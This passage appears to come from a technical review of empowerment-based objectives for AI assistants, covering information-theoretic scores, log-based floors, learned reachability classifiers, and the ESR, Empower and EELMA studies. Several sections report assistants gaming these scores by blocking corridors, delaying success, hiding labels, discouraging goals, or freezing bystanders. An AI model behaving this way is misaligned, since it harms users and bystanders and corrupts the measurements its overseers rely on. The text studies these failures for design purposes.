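Individual power detects the swap without any assumption about erratic commands, but it depends on the model of the person. If the model predicts that the person will learn to press the opposite button, individual power returns to 0.85 bits, and that score is wrong if the prediction is wrong.

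### How often the scores agree

The switch board and the swapped wires are designed to make the scores differ. To compare the scores in more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

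The four quantities came out in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits, about 55% of the goal revelation. The average individual power was 1.23 bits. This is consistent with the set-up, in which the best of eight random actions reaches a given goal about 47% of the time, since $\log_2(5 \times 0.47) \approx 1.23$.

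Five equally likely goals carry 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so a watcher would still have most of it after seeing the outcome. Nearly all of what remained, 1.69 bits, came from different actions leading to the same outcome by chance. Another 0.14 bits came from goals that shared the same best action. This happened in a third of the states, and no amount of watching can distinguish goals that lead to identical behavior.

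For choosing between states, the ranking matters more than the size of the scores:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of states that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.58 means the two scores rank about 79% of pairs in the same order. The floor rises with individual power, so the last row also gives the correlation between individual power and empowerment.

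Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates how well the scores agree on the best state. Two unrelated scores would choose the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also usually small. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88% of environments. An assistant that maximised one score would therefore usually do well on another, although not as well as it could.

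As the environments grew from three goals and four actions to eight goals and twelve actions, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 to 0.70, and real tasks are far larger than these environments.

The set-up also makes the scores more likely to agree. Every outcome is a goal, which rules out cases like the irrelevant switches, and the person always picks the best action for their goal, which rules out cases like the swapped wires. Adding either kind of case could make the scores disagree completely. The simulation also uses an exponent of 1, a single step and a person who makes no mistakes, all of which bring individual power closer to empowerment. These correlations therefore suggest what to expect under favourable conditions, not what to expect from a real assistant.

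### Estimating a floor from interaction logs

Individual power is hard to measure once people are using a system, because it depends on how well they would do at goals they didn't pursue. Logs record only what they did. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor on goal revelation that needs just two statistics:

- the success rate $p$, which is the share of windows in which the person achieved the goal they were pursuing
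- the average number of goals $k$ that a trajectory satisfied, whether or not the person was pursuing them

With $N$ goals, a goal picked at random is satisfied with probability $q = k/N$, which is how often the person would succeed by chance. The floor measures how far the actual success rate is from this figure:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose there are four goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and each trajectory satisfies one goal on average. Chance success is 25%, and the floor is

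$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.25} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.75} = 1.34 - 0.38 = 0.96 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 2. If each trajectory satisfied two goals on average, chance success would be 50% and the floor would fall to 0.28 bits, because the same success rate would say less about whether the system was responding to the person. Unlike the floor from individual power, this one allows a trajectory to satisfy several goals. With 1,000 independent windows, the random error in the success rate would typically change the 0.96 figure by about 0.05 bits.

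The difficult part is finding out which goal the person was pursuing in each window. If the goals are precisely defined, a program can check the logs to see which were satisfied, but usually only the person can say which one they were pursuing. An operator could ask a sample of users what they had wanted to do.

The formula also assumes that people pursue all the goals equally often, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose 90% of users want the first of four goals, and the system delivers that goal every time, whatever users do. The success rate is 90%, chance success appears to be 25%, and the formula gives 1.37 bits. True goal revelation is zero, because the outcome doesn't depend on the user's goal. The solution is to calculate chance success by shuffling the recorded goals among the windows and checking how often the shuffled goals are satisfied. Here that gives 90%, the same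 as the actual success rate, so the floor is correctly zero.

A high floor doesn't necessarily mean that people are succeeding, either. In the rewired example, each trajectory satisfies 0.9 goals on average, so chance success is 45%. With the correct wiring, people succeed 90% of the time and the floor is 0.65 bits. After the swap, nobody succeeds, but the floor rises to 0.86 bits because, measured in bits, a success rate of 0% is further from chance than 90% is. An operator should therefore always check the success rate alongside the floor and treat a rate below chance as a warning.

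Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want the floor used for monitoring and not as a training reward. They argue that rewarding a system for its score on a measurement corrupts the measurement. The example of the swapped wires shows one way this could happen, since an assistant could earn a higher reward by reliably giving people something they didn't want.

The assistant could also change which goals people attempt. Suppose users in the example with four goals succeed every time at three of them and 20% of the time at the fourth, which averages to 80%. If the assistant makes the fourth so frustrating that people stop attempting it, the recorded success rate rises to 100%. The formula then gives 2 bits instead of 0.96, although people have lost an option. Shuffling the goals reduces the figure to 1.58 bits, which is still an increase. The loss would be visible only in how often people attempt each goal,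 so an operator needs to track that too.

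## Learning reachability from data

The procedures described so far run rollouts in a simulator or work backwards through a list of states. An assistant that watches a kitchen through a camera, or a program as someone types it, can do neither, because nobody can list all the possible images or texts, or reset a real kitchen to try another sequence of actions. Designers of such assistants usually have recordings of what people did, and they can train a neural network on those to estimate which states people can reach.

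### Relabelling reached states as goals

A goal-conditioned value function takes a state and a goal and returns an estimate of the person's goal-attainment capability. The usual version, $Q(s,a,g)$, also takes the person's next action, and it learns from single recorded steps. If the person took action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } s' \text{ satisfies } g \\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

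where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The value of a state, $V(s,g)$, is 1 if the state satisfies the goal and otherwise the highest $Q$ over the person's actions.

When the goal is picked in advance, few recordings reach it, so nearly every training target is zero. Hindsight relabelling solves this by replacing the original goal with a state that the recording reached, typically the last one. For example, someone looking for the study might start in the hall, go through the corridor and the kitchen, and end up in the garden. They failed to find the study, but if the goal is relabelled as the garden, the recording shows a success in three steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives values of 0.9 in the kitchen, 0.81 in the corridor and 0.73 in the hall.

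The maximum in the formula lets the function combine recordings. If someone else walked from the bathroom to the corridor and stopped there, the bathroom also gets a value of 0.73 for the garden, although nobody walked from the bathroom to the garden.

Relabelling can mislead when outcomes are random. Suppose a door opens half the time when someone pushes it. If the designer relabels each recording only with the place where it ended, every example with the room behind the door as its goal is a success, and the function learns that pushing always works. The designer can avoid this by pairing every recorded step with some goals chosen without regard to how that recording ended.

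The reachability score of a state is then an average over $N$ sampled goals:

$$R(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(s, g_i)$$

This is the mean success probability from earlier, with discounting. Putting the same values into Heitzig and Potham's formula gives individual power instead. The network runs once per goal for each available action, so scoring a state against hundreds of goals takes little compute.

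Sampling goals from recorded states weights them by how much time people spent in each state. If 60% of the recorded states show someone at a desk, about 60% of the goals will be at the desk, and blocking the rest of the house will have little effect on the score. A designer can reduce this weighting by sampling a place first and then a state within it. Using the same goals to score every state also keeps random differences between samples from affecting the comparison.

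### Goal-reaching as a special case of empowerment

In images and continuous spaces, two states are almost never identical, so training usually rewards closeness to the goal instead of an exact match. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that this reward is a special case of variational empowerment.

In variational empowerment, an agent receives a code $z$ and acts on it, and a second network, the discriminator, guesses the code from a state $s$ that the agent visits. The lower bound on mutual information is then

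$$I(Z;S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the discriminator's guess and $p(z)$ is the distribution of the codes. Usually the agent and the discriminator both learn. In the special case, each code is a goal state, and the discriminator's guess is always a normal distribution centred on the agent's current state, with a fixed width $\sigma$. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is then $-\lVert z - s\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, which rewards the agent for being close to its goal.

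The special case therefore fixes what the codes mean, where the guess is centred and how wide it is. Choi and colleagues note that this keeps training stable, because the reward never changes, but makes the bound very loose. For example, suppose goals along a line and the person's arrival errors are normally distributed, with variances of 15 and 1 respectively. The mutual information is then 2 bits. The bound is 1.95 bits if $\sigma^2$ is 1, but only 0.63 bits if $\sigma^2$ is 16.

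The fixed centre has an advantage for an assistant because the score falls when the person succeeds less often. It amounts to always guessing that the person wanted whatever they got, as in the floor on goal revelation. If someone swapped the wires on the person's controls, a learned discriminator could learn the swap and keep guessing correctly, but a fixed one would start to guess wrongly.

Choi and colleagues also tested a version that learns a separate width for each coordinate. In a simulation with wind along one of two directions, the learned width was 0.37 for the calm direction and 1.65 for the windy one. The reward therefore put more weight on the coordinate the agent could control, which a summed variance does not do.

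Relabelling also helped when the discriminator was learned. With 1,000 codes for a simulated humanoid, the discriminator identified 10% correctly without relabelling and 76% with it.

### A classifier for true and random futures

The contrastive approach trains a classifier instead of using distances. For a recorded state and action, the designer draws a later state from the same recording. The number of steps ahead is random, with a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. The classifier learns to distinguish this later state from states drawn at random from the whole data set.

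If a true future and a random state are equally likely to appear, the odds that a given state $f$ is the true future are $p(f \mid s,a)$ to $p(f)$. A perfectly trained classifier's score is the logarithm of those odds:

$$\text{score}(s,a,f) = \log_2 p(f \mid s,a) - \log_2 p(f)$$

Take the person with two buttons, each of which gives the matching outcome 90% of the time. If they press each button half the time, both outcomes are equally common. The score is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ for the matching outcome and $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ for the other. The same numbers serve two purposes:

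- **Reachability.** Undoing the logarithm and multiplying by how common the outcome is gives $1.8 \times 0.5 = 90\%$, the chance that pressing left produces left.
- **Effective empowerment.** Averaging the score over what happens gives $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.1 \times 2.32 = 0.53$ bits, the mutual information between button and outcome.

With more than one starting state, the average also includes information about where the person already is. Someone locked in one of four equally common rooms would score 2 bits, because the room they are in predicts where they will be. To get effective empowerment, the designer subtracts the score of a second classifier that doesn't see the person's action. The second classifier also scores 2 bits here, so the difference is correctly zero. If there are few actions and their probabilities are known, the designer can make the same correction without a second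 classifier by averaging the first one's probabilities over the actions.

The reachability figure also differs from goal-attainment capability because it measures the chance of being at the goal at a random later moment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a person who reaches the goal after three steps scores 0.73 if they stay, the same as their capability, but only 0.07 if they leave after one step. For a designer who wants to know whether people can reach the goal at all, treating the goal as the end of the recording is the better choice.

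### Training an assistant on the classifier's score

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* turns this into a method for training assistants, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A successor representation describes a state by the states likely to follow it. ESR has three networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The first takes the state and both parties' actions, the second leaves out the person's action, and the third takes a possible future. A score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in two lists. Training repeats three steps:

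1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores the states and both sets of actions.
2. The program adjusts the networks so that true futures score higher than futures from other parts of the data.
3. The assistant receives a reward equal to the score with the person's action minus the score without it, and updates its policy.

The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can open a route that the person won't need until later. A version that maximised only the immediate reward did much worse.

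ESR doesn't need a simulator that can be reset to any state, but it can't be trained on old recordings alone. The assistant has to keep acting alongside the person and be able to see what the person does, and the researchers list both requirements as limitations. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the score, because ESR assumes that both parties share a view of the state.

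### The theorem linking empowerment to reward

The exact form of the paper's lower bound on average reward, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted total of effective empowerment, measured with natural logarithms, and $J$ is the person's reward averaged over the objectives they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. As before, $\beta$ is the person's reliability, and $e$ is about 2.72.

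The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a person's actions carry no more information about the distant future than about their objective, because the current action doesn't directly affect a state far enough ahead and is related to it only through the objective. The second shows that the actions of a person who chooses noisily carry only a limited amount of information about the objective, and that this limit depends on how much reward the person can expect.

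If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 2, average reward must be at least 0.43. If $\beta$ is 10, the minimum is only 0.09, so the same empowerment guarantees less reward to a more capable person. The result is also only a lower bound, so an assistant could raise the bound from 0.3 to 0.4 while the actual average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

The theorem assumes a long horizon, in addition to the earlier assumptions about rewards and reachable states. In that limit, the person's actions predict the future only because they reflect what the person wants. Opening a door for someone usually increases their influence over the next few steps, which the theorem doesn't directly cover. The grid experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, so the weight of later rewards halves about every seven steps.

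### Results against AvE

In Du and colleagues' block-moving grid, ESR and AvE ended up with similar rewards when there were two blocks, though AvE learned faster. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did significantly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate human players. Average rewards were:

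| Kitchen layout | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat every alternative in all three layouts. Its rewards were 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant's, a much smaller lead than it had over AvE in the Cramped Room. AvE scored 5.1 there, while random actions scored 69.3, which suggests that the AvE assistant mostly got in the way. These results are good evidence that a learned score works better than variance in complicated states. The researchers didn't test ESR with real people, so the results don't show how it would work with them.

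Yang and colleagues later trained assistants to maximise one person's effective empowerment and measured the effect on bystanders. They estimated it from simulated rollouts instead of a learned classifier. Other researchers have since applied effective empowerment to text.

### Assistants that complete a person's text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* treats the program text written so far as the state, the next token (a word or part of one) as the person's action, and future text as a substitute for reachable states. Effective empowerment is then the mutual information between the next token and the text that follows. It can't exceed the entropy of the next token, so it must be low when the text is predictable.

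The paper's method, Empower, uses this to decide what the assistant should write. It doesn't train the assistant to maximise a score. Instead, it prepares examples for ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to find the probability of the text after the cut, one token at a time.
3. Keep adding tokens while the probability of the whole piece stays above a threshold.
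4. Train the assistant to write that piece and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The first three have a joint probability of 90%, and all four have 54%. With a threshold of 80%, roughly the one used in the simulations, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the person. The language model isn't given the programming problem, so it can't assign text a high probability because the problem implies the answer.

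The entropy is the same as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice, but Empower uses it for a safer inference. Effective empowerment must be low when entropy is low, but it can also be low when entropy is high. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to the program.

The researchers tested Empower on 554 programming problems with two language models playing the programmer. The table shows the share of problems solved, next to the best of the alternatives tested, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length:

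| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although its lead of two percentage points in the fifth row is about one standard error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Against the baseline trained on 20-token completions, the average is about 107%, and only one pairing comes close to 192%. The comparison also doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so it doesn't measure how much any of the assistants helped.

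In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use Empower than an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a 31% higher rate but still a small share. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People may therefore have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less. The study used a threshold of about 6%, much looser than in the simulations, so it tested a less cautious version of Empower. The reported results cover preferences and editing, not whether people solved more problems.

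Predictable choices can still matter. Suppose a form includes an option to share the person's data, and people decline 99% of the time. The entropy of that choice is only 0.08 bits, so an assistant trained this way could fill in the answer. The person can reject the suggestion, but the method treats the choice the same way it treats boilerplate text.

### Measuring the influence of language-model agents

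*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the two-classifier method to agents that browse websites and use software tools. Its estimator, EELMA, measures the agent's own effective empowerment, not the user's. EELMA uses later observations, such as the text of a web page, in place of reachable states. A language model first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar lists.

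A program that counts distinct texts would treat "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at (2,1)" as different states, though both describe the same position. In a text version of a grid world with varied wording, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it was 0.44 bits for counting and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

Song and colleagues also found that stopping the agent from reasoning step by step before acting reduced its effective empowerment in the grid from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The available moves were the same, so the drop came entirely from how the agent behaved. A low score therefore doesn't prove that options are missing.

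Across 16 combinations of model and website type, EELMA's score had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task reward, compared with −0.04 to 0.16 for simpler measures of variety in the agent's behaviour. The cases where EELMA's score failed resemble the board of irrelevant switches. One model often left the test site for the real internet, which raised its score but did not complete the task. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models made up invalid commands and got varied error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

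The score picked out an important moment. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration page and let an agent look for them. The score averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the negative figure is an estimation error. The same method might find the choices an assistant should leave to a person if it took that person's actions as input, but this experiment didn't test that.

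### Typical errors in learned scores

Goals that don't appear in the data tend to score as unreachable. Suppose a building's recordings date from before it had a lift, and nobody in them visited the top floor. The classifier has no examples of people reaching that floor, and sampling goals from the recordings will never select it. An assistant could block the lift without lowering its own score. Rare destinations can also be missing from the data. If a person goes somewhere on one visit in 100, there is about a 13% chance that 200 recorded visits won't include it. A designer can add such goals by hand, but the network's estimates for them will be guesses until someone records attempts to reach them.

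Empower is safer on text unlike the language model's training data. The model assigns such text a low probability, so the assistant stops and leaves it for the person to write.

The classifier estimates effective empowerment, so learned scores also reflect what people did rather than everything they could have done. If two doors both work and a person used the first 95 times out of 100, the score is 0.29 bits instead of 1 bit. Because the classifier takes the action as an input, a designer can recover the full bit by running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on its predictions.

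That correction covers only the first action, because the classifier's predictions for later steps are still based on the person's usual behavior. If a goal takes three steps and people choose the right action 5% of the time at each, the predicted chance of success after the right first action is 0.25%. The value function with the maximum in its formula would correctly give 100%, ignoring discounting, as long as each step appears somewhere in the recordings.

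Taking the maximum also introduces a bias, because it favours actions whose values the network has overestimated. If ten actions each have a true success rate of 50% and the estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will average about 65%. The error is likely to be largest for actions people rarely took.

Recordings can also make a person seem to influence things they don't. Suppose it rains on half of all days, the forecast is always right, and a person takes an umbrella exactly when rain is forecast. If the state leaves out the forecast, the umbrella predicts the weather perfectly, and the classifier's estimate of the person's influence over the rain is 1 bit. Adding the forecast to the state removes the error. When the hidden cause is unknown, the designer needs some recordings in which people chose their actions at random.

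The assistant's behaviour can be another hidden cause. If an earlier assistant always held a door open, the recordings will show that people can get through it, and the score won't fall when a new assistant lets it close. ESR reduces this problem by giving the networks the assistant's action and collecting new data as the assistant changes. A designer who has only old recordings can't update the data this way, and should test the score by asking people to attempt a sample of goals with the new assistant.

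## Choosing the horizon, the model of the person and whose influence counts

An assistant trained on an accurate score can still be harmful, because the result depends on settings the designer chooses. If the horizon is too short, the assistant may keep a person out of a corridor they need to go down. If the score depends on the person's current habits, the assistant can raise it by leaving them undecided. The designer also decides whose influence the score includes, and the assistant has no reason to protect anyone else's.

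### How far ahead to look

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps in two small grid worlds, giving the helper a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7. In the Door grid, the leader could reach its target only while the helper stood on a switch. In the Dead End grid, the target was in a corridor that the helper could block.

The horizon determines how far the leader's options extend from a given state, while the discount factor determines how much weight the helper gives to the leader's options in later states. With a discount factor of 0.7, the weight halves about every two steps. With a factor of 0.1, the current step has 90% of the total weight.

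With the higher discount factor, the helper opened the door and kept the path clear when the horizon was long, but blocked the corridor that held the leader's target when the horizon was short. A corridor offers few moves, so over a short horizon the leader seems to lose options by going in.

A small example shows why this failure takes both settings. A room of 25 cells has a corridor four cells long leading off the middle of one wall. A person stands at the entrance and wants to walk to the far end and stay there. The helper can stand in a far corner of the room or in the first cell of the corridor, where it blocks the way and the person waits at the entrance. The person can step in four directions or stay put. The helper's total reward is the discounted sum of the end-state counts:

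| Horizon | Discount factor | Corridor open | Corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 46.7 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |

With a one-step horizon, the count is 5 at the open entrance, 3 inside the corridor and 2 at the far end. If the helper blocks the way, the count stays at 4. A helper with a discount factor of 0.1 gives most weight to the current step, so it leaves the way open to get 5 rather than 4. A helper with a discount factor of 0.7 gives more weight to the lower counts later in the corridor, so it blocks the way. With a 12-step horizon, the person can reach every free cell from anywhere, so blocking the corridor only removes options.

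At a discount factor of 0.7, the helper stops blocking the corridor when the horizon reaches 8 steps, twice the corridor's length. The horizon has to be this long because a person at the far end needs enough steps to come back out and cross much of the room. Setting it to the distance between the person and their likely goals would therefore make it too short.

The discount factor matters more in the Door grid, because the helper has to walk to the switch before the leader gains anything. If the walk takes three steps and opening the door adds ten reachable states from then on, the open door is worth 11.4 with a discount factor of 0.7 but only 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.1. In the second case, the helper would rather give the leader one extra option for a single step now.

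Ending the task when the person succeeds can bring the failure back even with a long horizon. In the corridor example, suppose the helper's reward stops once the person reaches the target. With a 12-step horizon and a discount factor of 0.7, leaving the corridor open earns the helper 77.6, while blocking it earns 83.3. The scores are always positive, so the helper earns more by delaying the person's success. To avoid this, the designer can let the helper keep receiving scores after the person succeeds.

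A very long horizon also has a drawback, because once the person has time to get everywhere, the count no longer depends on how long each trip takes. If an assistant turns a 3-step route into an 11-step detour, the count at a 12-step horizon doesn't change. Discounted goal-attainment capability would fall from 0.73 to 0.31, with a discount factor of 0.9 for each of the person's steps.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE on these grids, at horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only at a horizon of 3, but it blocked the leader's path at horizons of 3 and 12, so no single horizon worked in both grids.

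Variance may explain the blocking at 12 steps. A person who chooses at random among five actions has a position variance of 0.8 per step in open space but only 0.4 in a corridor, where sideways moves do nothing. Until the random walks reach walls, a corridor halves the variance at every horizon, so looking further ahead doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to keep people out of corridors. This doesn't explain why AvE left the door shut at 12 steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but AvE's poor results against ESR in larger grids suggest the weakness is real.

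### When the person makes up their mind

A model of how a person currently behaves reflects what they want as well as what they can do. Suppose someone faces four labelled doors, each leading to a different room. They want door A, so they choose it 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The entropy of their choice is 0.24 bits, but the capacity is 2 bits.

As in the earlier example with ten doors, an assistant can raise this entropy by making the preferred option worse. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model and values room A at 1 and the other rooms at 0. If the assistant halves the value of room A, for instance by filling it with boxes, the person chooses it 77% of the time. The entropy rises from 0.24 to 1.15 bits, while the person's expected value falls from 0.97 to 0.38.

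The assistant could also withhold information. Without labels, the person has to guess, and chooses each door a quarter of the time. The table compares several measures, assuming that with labels, people choose the door they want 97% of the time, whichever door it is:

| | Labelled doors | Unlabelled doors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy for one person who wants door A | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Entropy averaged over people who want different doors | 2 bits | 2 bits |
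| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 1.76 bits | 0 bits |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 1.91 bits | −2 bits |

If the assistant models one person closely enough to predict which door they want, it gains 1.76 bits by taking down the labels. Averaging the model over many possible goals removes that incentive, because the people who want door A balance those who want the other doors, but it gives the assistant no reason to put labels up. The assistant has a reason to do that only under measures that compare the outcome with what the person wanted.

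Each door reliably leads to a different room, so effective empowerment equals the entropy here. It is therefore also higher for someone who guesses than for someone who knows where they are going.

Assuming that the person acts at random also prevents the score from falling when they become decisive, and it gives a lower bound on empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the first version of their study of bystanders, called this a worst-case assumption for when the assistant doesn't know how the person will act. They also claimed that it gives a lower bound on effective empowerment, but the doors example contradicts this. Random choice gives 2 bits there, while the effective empowerment of the person who wants door A is only 0.24 bits.

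Franzmeyer and colleagues' foraging and tag experiments don't settle whether an assistant would exploit a decisive person, because success and action entropy increased together in both games. In the foraging game, a cooperative partner raised the leader's action entropy, probably because more of the leader's moves could then lead to an apple. In tag, a runner with pursuers close by has few good moves, so protecting it also gives it more choice. A fairer test would include a task in which the leader does best by sticking to one option, and would check whether the helper lets it do so.

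An assistant that has to estimate the person's policy by watching them, which those experiments didn't require, may also miss options the person rarely uses. Over 20 visits to the four doors, there is a 54% chance that the person uses door A every time, which would make the estimated entropy zero. The assistant would then have no evidence that the other three doors work, and could lock them without changing its score.

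### Influence that passes through the assistant

Franzmeyer and colleagues condition on the assistant's actions, which stops the assistant from raising the score just by moving around. But this can also hide influence that the person has through the assistant.

Suppose an assistant can serve a person tea or coffee in one of three ways. It can toss a coin to pick the drink, bring whichever drink the person asks for, or put both on the table and let the person choose. In the second and third cases, the person picks each drink half the time.

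| | Tosses a coin | Follows the request | Leaves both on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state count | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| End-state entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy once the assistant's action is known | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the assistant tosses a coin to decide which drink to bring, both drinks remain reachable, but the person no longer determines which one arrives. The number of reachable goals and the entropy of the end states don't reflect this loss. A score conditioned on the assistant's action does, because it is zero here, but it is also zero for an assistant that follows requests, since the drink the assistant brings fully determines the outcome in both cases. A helper trained on this score would leave both drinks on the table rather than take orders, even if the person can't get up.

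Empowerment separates the cases correctly because it measures how much the person's actions change the result, with the assistant's rule treated as part of the world. A designer can do the same in a simulator by letting the assistant follow its policy during the rollouts. This takes more computation because the scores have to be updated as the policy changes during training. ESR is a partial solution. It conditions only on the assistant's current action, so a request that affects what the assistant does later still counts.

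Other people can create the same illusion of choice. Yang and colleagues point out that Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures assume that only the person's own actions affect which states are available to them. If a stranger opens or closes a gate at random, the person may end up on either side of it, so both sides count as reachable. Conditioning on the assistant's action doesn't help, because the stranger causes the variation.

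### Other people in the same space

A hospital robot that helps a nurse also shares the wards with patients and other staff. Yang and colleagues studied this situation with one user, whom the assistant tries to help, and one bystander, whose interests aren't part of the assistant's reward. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small grid worlds with walls and boxes. Each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal, independently of the other, so one person's success doesn't have to come at the other's expense.

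They define disempowerment by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the discounted total of the bystander's empowerment, averaged over starting states, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

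The first version of the study compared estimated empowerment, AvE's variance, the end-state count and end-state entropy as objectives on four example grids. On a grid where the assistant could push and pull boxes, all four objectives led it to free the user by moving a box into a hallway, which blocked the bystander. The measures that need less computation therefore caused the same harm as estimated empowerment, as one would expect, since they don't account for the bystander.

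Four grids chosen by the researchers can't show how common the problem is. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generated 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid, with 100 for each of four sets of abilities. It replaced the three cheaper measures with an assistant that pursues the user's goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

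| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues give an overall range of 27% to 96%, which covers both objectives. For empowerment alone, the range is 27% to 56%.

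The two objectives harmed bystanders about equally when the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it. When it could move boxes from anywhere, pursuing the user's goal did significantly more harm. Assistance that pursues a known goal can therefore harm bystanders too, although the first version of the paper could suggest that only goal-free assistance does. An assistant given the user's exact goal gains even less from keeping the rest of the grid open.

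The power to freeze the bystander for three steps made the largest difference, raising the rate from 58% to 96% for assistants that pursued the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to remove it. For assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate went from 31% to 27%, a change that could easily be chance with 100 layouts. The researchers say these assistants gain less by stopping the bystander because the empowerment score already treats the bystander's movements as random.

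### How the bystanders lost influence

Yang and colleagues examined the layouts with the most disempowerment and found a different cause for each set of abilities. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. It did this when it maximised empowerment but not when it pursued the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes moved them from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap and stood in it, though not in every training run.

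In the layout examined for assistants that could move any box, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. An assistant pursuing the user's goal left the bystander there, because the goal never appeared in that corner and the assistant had no reason to clear it. An assistant that maximised empowerment did less harm, because the corner was one of the places the user might go.

Whether this last case counts as disempowerment depends on the reference assistant. A reference assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone looks worse by comparison. Compared with a reference assistant that does nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. The published rates therefore combine harm the assistant caused with help it failed to give.

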